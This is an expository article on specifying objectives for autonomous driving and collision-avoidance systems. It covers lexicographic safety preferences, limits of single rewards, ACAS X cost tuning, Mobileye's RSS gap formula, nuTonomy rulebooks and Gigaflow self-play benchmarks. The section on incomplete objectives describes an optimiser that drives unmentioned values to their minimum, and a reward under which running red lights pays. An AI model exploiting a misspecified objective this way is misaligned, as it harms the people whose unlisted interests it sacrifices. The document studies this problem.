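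No finite penalty can reproduce the stricter rule that no saving of time justifies any extra risk of a collision. Suppose a score adds one point per minute saved and subtracts λ times the added probability of a collision. If λ is 10 million, saving one minute outweighs any added probability below one in 10 million. Raising λ lowers that threshold but never to zero. Under the stricter rule, no added probability exactly offsets a minute saved, so the rule violates continuity.

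Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility except continuity, they correspond to a list of numbers compared in order, like words in a dictionary, where a later number matters only if all the earlier ones tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that act over many steps, and gives a simple condition, Safety First, that reduces the list to two numbers. Safety First assumes one unsafe outcome so bad that any gamble with some chance of it is worse than every gamble with none. The agent then compares policies by their probability of staying safe, and by expected reward only when those probabilities are equal.

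Shakerinava and colleagues prove that strict priorities always allow one fixed, non-random policy that is best from every starting point. Under a limit, by contrast, the best policy can depend on where trips start and may need to choose some actions at random. The proof for strict priorities requires every number on the list to be discounted over time, so it does not directly cover the Safety First model, where the safety number is not discounted.

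For driving, the bigger difficulty is that every trip carries some risk of a collision that a parked car avoids, so an agent that strictly put collision risk first would never drive. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only objectives that people would never trade against each other, and that such cases may be uncommon. An earlier algorithm, published by Wray and colleagues in 2015, lets each objective fall short of its best value by a set amount to improve the next one. This allows the car to drive, but someone again has to choose how much risk to accept, a choice that engineers who rank traffic rules also face.

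A large penalty can still imitate a strict priority in an environment that is known and does not change. If any two routes on a map have either the same collision probability or probabilities that differ by at least one in a million, and no route saves more than 60 minutes over another, then any λ above 60 million always selects the safest route. That is no longer guaranteed if a new road creates a route whose collision probability differs from another's by less than one in a million.

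### Rankings that no reward reproduces

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine how far these problems extend. The answer depends largely on what it means to express a task. If a task is just one desired policy, some reward always makes that policy optimal, provided the policy is not random and depends only on the current situation. Skalse and Abate use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank every policy in the intended order. Training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

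Their first theorem covers agents with several objectives. If any single reward ranks policies in the intended order, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does so too. Four common ways of combining objectives therefore fail, except in degenerate cases such as two objectives that always agree:

| Rule | How it ranks policies |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the first objective, then by the next one if there is a tie |
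| Worst case | By the lowest score on any objective |
| Thresholds met | By the number of objectives that reach a set level |
| Constraint | By the second objective, once the first reaches a set level |

Under the worst-case rule, for example, an agent that can earn one point on either of two objectives at each step should choose whichever is behind. That choice depends on what the agent has earned so far, which a reward based only on the current step cannot reflect. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. By this theorem, a single reward number is enough for the taxi only if the exchange rates between the three stay the same, however late or safe the taxi already is.

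The second theorem concerns risk aversion. Economists model a cautious person with a curved utility function, so that a guaranteed $900,000 can be worth more than an even chance of $2 million. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward function's return can equal such a curve applied to the return of another. If two rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant, which leaves the attitude to risk unchanged. In practice the discount factor is almost always above 0.5.

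"Every conceivable run" is a stronger assumption, since most of those runs are impossible in any given city. In some environments that allow only certain runs, a designer can build a reward with the right curve. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the same reward could produce different behaviour elsewhere.

The third theorem covers instructions about what an agent could do, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks. Their example is that the agent should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it does. A driving equivalent is that the car should always be able to pull over for an ambulance. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express such a task, for instance by penalising each stretch of road with nowhere to stop. But if the instruction really depends on what the agent could do, no single reward expresses it in all environments.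 If roadworks close a hard shoulder, for example, the list of penalised stretches is out of date even though the instruction has not changed.

These theorems limit what one reward per step can express, but a machine can still learn some objectives beyond that limit. Algorithms already exist for strict priorities, constraints and some tasks involving risk or possibility. Skalse and Abate also sketch a general method for handling several objectives. If a smooth formula combines the expected totals, software can adjust the policy directly to increase the formula's result, without first turning the formula into a reward.

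More memory helps in other cases. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first draw always gives a total of 1. If the objective subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy is better. A reward can make the second policy the single best one, but only if it takes the first draw into account.

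### When the objective leaves something out

The designers discussed so far knew what they wanted but had no way to write it down. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an objective that omits some of what people value. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so not all attributes can be high at once. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes and raises its value step by step until it can go no higher.

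Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how much harm this can do. Let x be a car's progress and y its consideration for other road users. Suppose the public's utility is U = −e<sup>−x</sup> − e<sup>−y</sup>, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, and suppose x + y cannot exceed 0. The car starts out slow and very considerate, at x = −1 and y = 1, and its objective mentions only x:

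| Progress x | Consideration y | Public utility U |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

Pursuing the incomplete objective raises utility at first, so a team that tested the car early would see progress and utility rise together. Utility falls later, when the car gives up increasingly valuable consideration for progress that is worth less and less.

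Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which this must happen. First, for any chosen level of utility, the set of feasible worlds that give at least that level must be compact. This roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, typically because of diminishing returns. Second, an unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough for the chosen level. When both conditions hold, completely optimising any incomplete objective pushes utility below that level. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete objective can be pursued in a way that avoids the loss. In the example, if a law kept y from falling below −1, the car would end up no worse than where it started.

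Several of the model's assumptions are harsher than the conditions of real driving. The robot optimises without end, whereas real training stops and a real car has limited abilities. The attributes also compete for the same resources, so lowering one always frees resources to raise another. On the road, an omitted attribute can depend on one that the objective includes. The Tartu car, for example, had no reward for obeying stop signs but sometimes stopped near them for other vehicles, presumably because collisions carried a penalty. The theorem shows that a good early result is weak evidence about what more optimisation will do, but it does not imply that every omission ends in disaster.

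Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, assuming also that utility and the resource limit are smooth. In the first, the robot must leave unchanged every attribute that its objective doesn't mention. Any gain on its objective then also raises utility. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, which they consider difficult. The restriction can also block useful changes. In the example, holding y at 1 leaves no room to raise x.

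The second remedy is to update the objective at regular intervals. This fails if the robot can be wasteful, because it might destroy a great deal of something the objective omits for a tiny gain. The only safe course is then to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, a person can guarantee improvement by always naming the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they use. In the car example, the person would reward progress until progress and consideration mattered equally, at x = 0, and then stop the car or change the objective. The person must make updates quickly relative to how fast the robot changes the world, and must also see the current state and know which attributes now matter most.

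The two remedies are sure to reach the best possible state only when combined. At each update, the objective includes the attributes that matter most and least, and the robot holds all the others constant. Combining them requires the assumptions behind both, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each would be hard to satisfy in practice.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that no amount of care can remove every omission from an objective. They compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers have long held that such contracts are practically impossible. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the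 crop.

Many of the reasons also apply to machines. Designers cannot think of everything, and covering each case takes time and money. The Tartu team made this kind of saving when it chose to treat stop signs as yield signs. Some things are also too hard to measure or teach. And designers may leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

The comparison also applies to tasks with several parts. Economists have shown that strong pay incentives for work that is easy to measure draw effort away from work that is not. For example, a teacher whose salary depends on test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car, where speed is easy to reward and cooperation with other drivers is not. Rewarding speed less strongly than engineers could may lead to better driving overall. This is the same trade-off as in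 the example of progress and consideration, and here the gap arises because cooperation is hard to measure.

Human contracts work despite being incomplete because institutions fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. A vase stands in the way, which the contract does not mention. The worker walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Courts and social norms have in effect added a term to the contract. A robot with the same reward per box lacks that term, so it knocks the vase over.

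A general rule to avoid damage would not solve the problem, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. Nobody cares about it if the boxes hold medical supplies that patients urgently need, but those same patients may care very much if it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn, and that count this condemnation against an action even when the written reward does not include it. They offer this as a conjecture and a research programme, without a working system. In a related method, inverse reward design, an agent treats its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

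The analogy explains why gaps exist better than it shows how to close them. A worker has her own interests, so an employer has to give her a reason to serve his. A driving policy has no wages to lose, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that penalties imposed from outside are hard to transfer to machines. A court can also settle a dispute after the fact, and the next worker can learn from the ruling. A trained policy consults neither its reward function nor court rulings on the road, so someone has to turn the ruling into a new reward, limit or set of training data before the car drives differently.

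Language models may narrow that gap, since they learn from text full of norms and can read a ruling directly. But *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) considers complete contracts infeasible for AI systems and describes the implications of incomplete contracting for language models as underexplored.

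## Safety limits and ranked rules set by engineers and standards bodies

The research teams behind the reward functions in the audit chose their own numbers, whereas engineers, pilots' unions and regulators have to agree on how a new collision-avoidance system behaves before it can fly on airliners. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) went through this process. It advises pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close, and it chooses its advice by minimising a cost function. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it with other organisations for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For cars, the driver-assistance company Mobileye has published a formula for the minimum safe gap, and the driverless-car company nuTonomy has published a method for ranking rules.

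### How ACAS X picks an advisory

ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry. TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines, and if they would pass too close, it picks the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough separation, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and their pilots follow its advice.

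Pilots do not always follow TCAS instructions. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. Engineers later changed the logic to cover that situation, but changing TCAS is slow because a new rule can have unpredictable effects elsewhere. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

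ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how a computer fills it in. For vertical advice, each entry describes a situation by the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time left until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The table can cover up to 10 million situations. A probabilistic model gives the chance of moving from one situation to another, allowing for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond sooner or later than expected.

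The designers then assign costs. A near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a very large cost. Issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing its direction has a small one. If c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in situation s, and P gives the chance of each next situation s′, the expected total cost is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

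where V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′ onwards. The computer starts at the moment of the possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. This method, called dynamic programming, accounts for every possible path without listing them all. It took about ten minutes on a desktop computer of the time and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

In an invented example, a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10. If the chance of a near collision is 3% without an advisory and 0.5% with a climb advisory, the expected penalty is 30 without the advisory and 10 + 5 = 15 with it, so the system advises a climb. If the chance without an advisory is only 1.2%, the expected penalty is 12, which is less than 15, so the system gives none. With these penalties, an advisory is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a near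 collision by at least one percentage point. The ratio between the two penalties is therefore a risk tolerance, much like the indifference point of a driving reward.

Once a second during flight, the system estimates a set of possible positions for both aircraft and weights each by its likelihood. It averages the table's penalties over these positions and picks the action with the lowest average. Some of its advice surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, ACAS X may delay its advisory until one is higher, because an early advisory might have to be reversed.

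### Fifteen months of retuning

The costs needed a lot of adjustment. Holland and colleagues describe nine versions produced over fifteen months. The developers tested each version by simulating millions of encounters generated from nine months of American radar data and replaying more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They then listed the unacceptable results, identified the costs responsible and changed those costs.

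The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which turned a weighted penalty into a hard constraint. The first three versions also issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the instructions to climb or descend that disrupt a flight. The team then raised the general penalty for an alert and added one that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds.

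The final version in the study compared with TCAS as follows:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% | −59% |
| Near collisions caused by the system's own advice | 1.62% | 0.81% | −50% |
| All alerts | – | – | −59% |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | – | – | −28% |
| Reversals | – | – | −65% |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | – | – | −53% |
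| Advisories later strengthened | – | – | +6% |

The risk ratio is the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it. Holland and colleagues report an overall fall in alerts of 59% in their summary and 50% in their main text, and do not explain the difference. These results come from simulations that use a standard model of how pilots respond, so they compare the two systems under the same conditions but do not measure how ACAS X performs in service.

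Holland and colleagues based the acceptable level of risk on the old system, TCAS. They required ACAS X to match or beat it on every measure, without first deciding how many collisions the public should tolerate. They nevertheless accepted the rise in strengthened advisories, because ACAS X starts with the mildest advice predicted to be safe and strengthens it only if necessary.

In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that an earlier version of ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways. The developers had also left these common approaches out of the model, because they carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. As a result, the table treated a normal landing as a possible conflict, although the penalties themselves were not wrong. The remedy was a separate table, ACAS Xo, which a crew can use for a selected aircraft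 during such an approach.

### Approval and service

Committees run by two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, reviewed ACAS X. Their members include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and unions for pilots and controllers, who approve standards by consensus. Outside groups also evaluated the system for the committees. RTCA accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The FAA then issued an order on how manufacturers should build compliant equipment, and the International Civil Aviation Organization publishes matching requirements for its member countries.

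Developers found problems in test flights that had not appeared in simulation. Katz and colleagues report that developers flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct both the system and the simulator. In a later evaluation, an aircraft carrying ACAS X flew across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic warnings and its tracking of other aircraft. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a record of every advisory to climb, descend or level off, so regulators can also look for faults after approval.

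In October 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the system that regulators require. They expect it to operate alongside ACAS X for a long time, so the two systems share a method for coordinating their advice. Developers have designed versions of ACAS X for drones and helicopters. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington even though TCAS worked as designed. Katz and colleagues cite the accident as a reason to extend ACAS X to helicopters.

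### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's proposal for cars, starts from doubt that test driving can prove a car safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours and assume that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting over. The result would also depend partly on luck, since a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of driving a billion hours without one.

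They propose instead to define careful driving mathematically, based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. A car boxed in on all sides cannot prevent others from hitting it, so RSS requires only that it never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)²/(2b<sub>r</sub>) − v<sub>f</sub>²/(2b<sub>f</sub>)

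or zero if the result is negative. The formula assumes that the car in front, travelling at v<sub>f</sub>, suddenly brakes at its maximum rate b<sub>f</sub>. The rear car, travelling at v<sub>r</sub>, takes a time ρ to respond and in the worst case accelerates at a throughout that time. The first two terms give the distance it covers before responding. The third is its stopping distance when it brakes at b<sub>r</sub> or harder, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front.

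Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second and the acceleration is 3 m/s². The gap then depends on the assumed braking:

| Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 35 m |

The formula contains no probability of a crash, but the values a designer assumes determine how much risk is accepted. If the designer assumes braking of 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the rear car can hit the stopped car in front at about 45 km/h. Assuming 4 m/s² avoids that crash but requires a longer gap, which reduces the capacity of a lane of five-metre cars at this speed from about 2,500 cars an hour to 1,500.

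*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to show that cars travelling in line do not collide if they follow the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It also turns the verified model into code and compares the model with a driving simulation. The proof cannot establish whether a particular car on a particular road will brake at 6 m/s², or what counts as careful driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

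### Who chooses the braking values

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said the values should come from discussion with regulators, and asked for that discussion to start early. The industry's main effort so far has been IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). For each scenario it covers, the standard defines the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake.

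A second document, IEEE 3321, covers the values themselves. It gives guidance on how to identify reasonably foreseeable values for a scenario, update them as the scenario develops, and validate the choice by examining what the safety model then does (IEEE, 2024). The working group wrote it for developers and other companies in the industry. IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* page says that the choice can take account of different performance targets, but warns that following the guidance does not guarantee a safe system. The developer therefore chooses the values unless a regulator intervenes. Two companies could presumably both follow the standard while one company's cars keep 43 metres from the car in front and the other's keep 24.

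Industry employees have also led the working group. In June 2022, when Jack Weast of Intel stepped down as chair, IEEE (2022) listed Francesca Favarò of Waymo as acting chair and Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary. This gives the group expertise, but its members' employers have an interest in shorter gaps and faster trips. Aviation's committees also include manufacturers, but they agree on a single specification, published with its computer code, so a manufacturer of ACAS X units does not choose its own cost function.

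IEEE has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, which it planned as an extension to more scenarios and more types of road user. The amendment's IEEE listing shows no further active projects for the group.

### Ranking rules that conflict

A car may have to decide whether to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry, and a safe gap does not help it decide. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used at nuTonomy for conflicts like this. Each rule gives a possible path a score of zero if the path complies and a higher score the more the path violates the rule. A speed-limit rule can count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people can measure the energy that a crash transfers to their bodies. With these scores, the car can choose the least bad path even when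 every path breaks a rule.

A rulebook ranks rules but can leave some pairs unranked, which mathematicians call a partial order. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

Take a car whose lane is blocked by a stationary vehicle. It has four paths, and a 1 means that the path breaks the rule:

| Path | Stays blocked | Crosses the line | Passes too close |
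|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops behind the vehicle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c: crosses the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d: crosses the line on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule against staying blocked ranks highest. The rules against crossing the line and passing too close rank next, with neither above the other, and a preference for short paths ranks last. All three paths that get past the vehicle are therefore better than stopping, and c is better than d because it is shorter. The rulebook does not rank b against c. Ranking the line rule above the clearance rule makes the car squeeze past within its lane, while the reverse order makes it cross the line. Censi and colleagues ran both versions through the planner for their Renault test car, and the planned paths changed as expected.

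An agent that strictly minimises collision probability would have to stay parked, but a car with a rulebook can drive. Its rules score predicted paths, and on an ordinary street many paths score zero for collisions, so the lower-ranked rules determine which of these the car takes. How much risk the car tolerates therefore depends partly on the predictions and on thresholds such as the minimum clearance. Censi and colleagues suggest learning that clearance from data so that the car can adapt to local driving habits.

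Another of their tests involves a much harder value judgement. In the planner's model of the scene, two vehicles have suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the oncoming lane, and the car cannot stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the oncoming lane, where the longer path gives it more room to slow down before impact. If the rulebook gives higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being to blame. Censi and colleagues say this example fully captures the idea behind RSS.

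Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, developed after public discussion, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, instead of engineers, and that manufacturers should decide the rest. They support this division with a proof that a manufacturer can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. But merging rules means that someone must again choose how to weight them. In one of their examples, a single score adds the penalty for changing lanes near a junction to a penalty for sharp turning, and the weight on turning determines which path the car takes.

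Their production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups, including rare ones such as not frightening farm animals. Translating traffic law into machine-readable form is a separate task.

### Whether people agree with the ranking

*ScenicRules*, a benchmark published in February 2026, compares a ranked rulebook with human judgements from the Reasonable Crowd dataset, in which people chose the better of two driving paths. The rulebook agreed with the crowd's preference in about 80% of cases, close to the median annotator's rate of about 84%. Even though its designers had not fitted it to the data, the rulebook also matched people's choices better than an earlier one supplied with the dataset.

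In a further test, the researchers tuned the priorities separately for each scenario, and accuracy rose. They conclude that people's preferences depend on context. Part of the gain may come from the tuning itself, since many separate rankings can fit the data more closely than a single one. But if the conclusion is right, a regulator that fixes one national ranking will sometimes require driving that most people consider worse. A ranking that matches people's preferences can still be wrong if they have misjudged the danger.

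### Arguments for and against fixed limits

The main advantage of a fixed limit is that outsiders can check it. Anyone can recalculate the 43-metre gap and dispute the braking value behind it, which is impossible with a reward weight inside a trained policy. A proof also covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including those that never came up in a road test. IEEE makes this case for formal safety models in a paper on applying its standard. RSS also does not depend on how the rest of the software works, so a company can retrain its driving policy and check the new version against the same limit.

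The argument is weaker for ACAS X. A committee can discuss its small set of costs, but nobody can read a table with millions of entries. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) notes that the table only approximates aircraft motion on a grid of discrete points, so its advice is optimal for the model but not necessarily for real flight. Engineers therefore check the system by plotting its advice, examining hundreds of encounters individually, and using a learning program to search for the most likely failures.

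Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would object to relying on simulation here. They point out that a simulator can predict accidents accurately for one driving policy and fail for another, because the new policy may confuse people in a way nobody modelled. Unfamiliar advice could confuse pilots in the same way. The ACAS X programme addressed this with test flights and in-service monitoring, which can find common problems but are unlikely to reveal very rare ones.

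A limit can also be too cautious. More than 80% of TCAS alerts in the American data occurred during normal operations, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report that some operators turned off its manoeuvre advice during parallel approaches because it interfered so often, which removed the protection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise say that a car that drives too defensively will confuse other drivers and block traffic. The usual answer is to adjust the numbers. ACAS X reduced both alerts and collision risk, but this was possible because TCAS predicted traffic crudely. Under the RSS formula, allowing a shorter gap at the same speed always requires assuming better brakes, a quicker response or gentler braking by the car in front.

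Some conflicts stay unresolved under any of these designs. When several aircraft approach at once, ACAS X rates each manoeuvre by its worst expected result across all of them and picks the least bad. In an example from Katz and colleagues, two aircraft are equally close on the left and on the right, so neither turn is better and the system advises no manoeuvre. Censi and colleagues defend gaps in a rulebook as useful freedom for whoever builds the car. That is reasonable for comfort, but if regulators leave a safety conflict unranked, such as what to do when a stopped school bus blocks the lane, the company's engineers will decide it instead. Aviation has settled its best-known conflict of this kind by requiring pilots to put the system's advice ahead of a controller's instructions.

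All three designs also depend on correct perception. If a car's sensors put the vehicle ahead ten metres too far away, the RSS formula will approve a gap that is ten metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend that at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. If each system fails dangerously once in about 30,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each system's failure rate with recorded data, and the paper proposes a dataset of about 100,000 hours. But heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, in which case multiplying the two rates greatly underestimates the risk. ACAS X deals with part of the problem by averaging its costs over several possible positions for each aircraft it detects. However, it will not detect a glider without a transponder, the radio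 device that reports an aircraft's altitude, unless it also has a radar or camera that can find the glider.

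## Driving policies trained in simulation and tested on other roads

Nobody can check a trained driving policy the way they can check the RSS formula, so most of the evidence about how it will behave somewhere new comes from tests on maps and in traffic that were not part of its training. The most successful tests of this kind involve Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a single policy by self-play, with that policy controlling every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and was trained without any human driving data. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

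### The reward and its random weights

These are the main terms of the Gigaflow reward:

| Event | Points | Random weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | 1 | None |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 |
| Each comfort limit exceeded, per step | −weight | 0 to 0.1 |

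Smaller terms reward keeping to the lane and moving forwards, and penalise reversing and taking time. With the strictest weights, a crash at 10 metres per second loses 4 points, the same number that four waypoints earn. The penalty for a crash is therefore low, as it is in the Tartu reward.

Discounting future rewards can make it worthwhile for a car to run a long red light. Gigaflow multiplies a reward by 0.999 for every step of 0.3 seconds, so a reward one minute away keeps about 82% of its value. Suppose the rest of a trip is worth 4 points. Waiting a minute at a red light then loses about 0.7 points, and any car whose red-light weight is below 0.7 does better by driving through. Waiting ten seconds loses only 0.13 points, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in the simulator to ten seconds. They report that the policy still waited at the much longer red lights it occasionally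 met in later tests. The objective carried over to those tests partly because the simulator had avoided the long waits that make running a light worthwhile.

### Why unpredictable neighbours help

If every vehicle has the same fixed weights, each can learn exactly how the others respond. A car can pull into a small gap because the car behind always brakes. That habit stops working when the car behind responds differently.

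Gigaflow counters this with reward conditioning, drawing new random weights for each road user at the start of every episode. A road user cannot observe anyone else's weights or destination. An approaching car may have a high collision weight or one near zero, and a few cars will drive against the traffic. A policy that relies on others to brake will sometimes crash, so training favours one that can still avoid a collision if they don't.

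The team also added drivers who behave erratically regardless of their weights. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The team excluded the erratic drivers' own experience from training, so the policy learns to cope with them without imitating them. The simulation also randomly varies vehicle sizes, steering response and traffic-light timings.

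After training, an operator can choose a driving style by setting the weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the policy was more likely to run red lights when the red-light weight was lower, and more likely to turn round in the road when the weight on lane direction was low. They also ran 200 random combinations of weights. The six settings that best explained the differences in the car's path concerned lane position, comfort and how closely the car had to approach each waypoint, and did not include the collision weight.

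Sisask and colleagues measured the effect of the weights in their simulator. Vehicles with a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle. Raising the weight on leaving the road helped vehicles avoid the edge only up to a quarter of the maximum. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a conditioned policy crashed slightly more often when set to drive cautiously than on normal settings, which the paper attributes to hesitation in dense traffic.

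### Gigaflow's results on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy without further training on CARLA and on two benchmarks made from recorded traffic. The first of these, nuPlan, uses drives from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The second, Waymax, is a simulator that runs scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The policy beat systems that other teams had trained or designed by hand for each benchmark:

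| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 90 |
| nuPlan Val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

The Waymax comparison uses a score that the Gigaflow team devised, because Waymax has no overall score. The team gave the earlier systems full marks for progress, which favours those systems.

The policy had trained on stretched, skewed and mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps, so the roads in CARLA were not entirely new to it. Only the nuPlan and Waymax tests used unfamiliar maps. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that a planner that follows its lane, checks for collisions and by design cannot change lanes scores 92.1 on the same nuPlan scenarios, which makes the policy's result there less impressive.

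The collision counts are stronger evidence. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and the team watched all of them. It judged nine unavoidable because of sensor noise or an impossible starting state, such as another road user inside the car's outline. In four, the car was standing still or swerving when a simulated pedestrian who could not react walked into it. In the other two, another vehicle had run a red light. The team therefore attributes none of the 15 to its policy. The benchmark's automatic check for at-fault collisions is less favourable, giving the policy 98.4 out of 100.

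The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The developers attribute 55.6% of them to the simulated traffic, which sometimes swerved into the car, and 41.7% to scenes that began with a collision already under way. They consider the remaining five, or one in about 8,800 scenarios, avoidable and the policy's fault. These are the developers' own judgements, though they supply a video of every reported infraction. Each recorded scenario lasts only 8 to 14 seconds and covers less than 100 metres.

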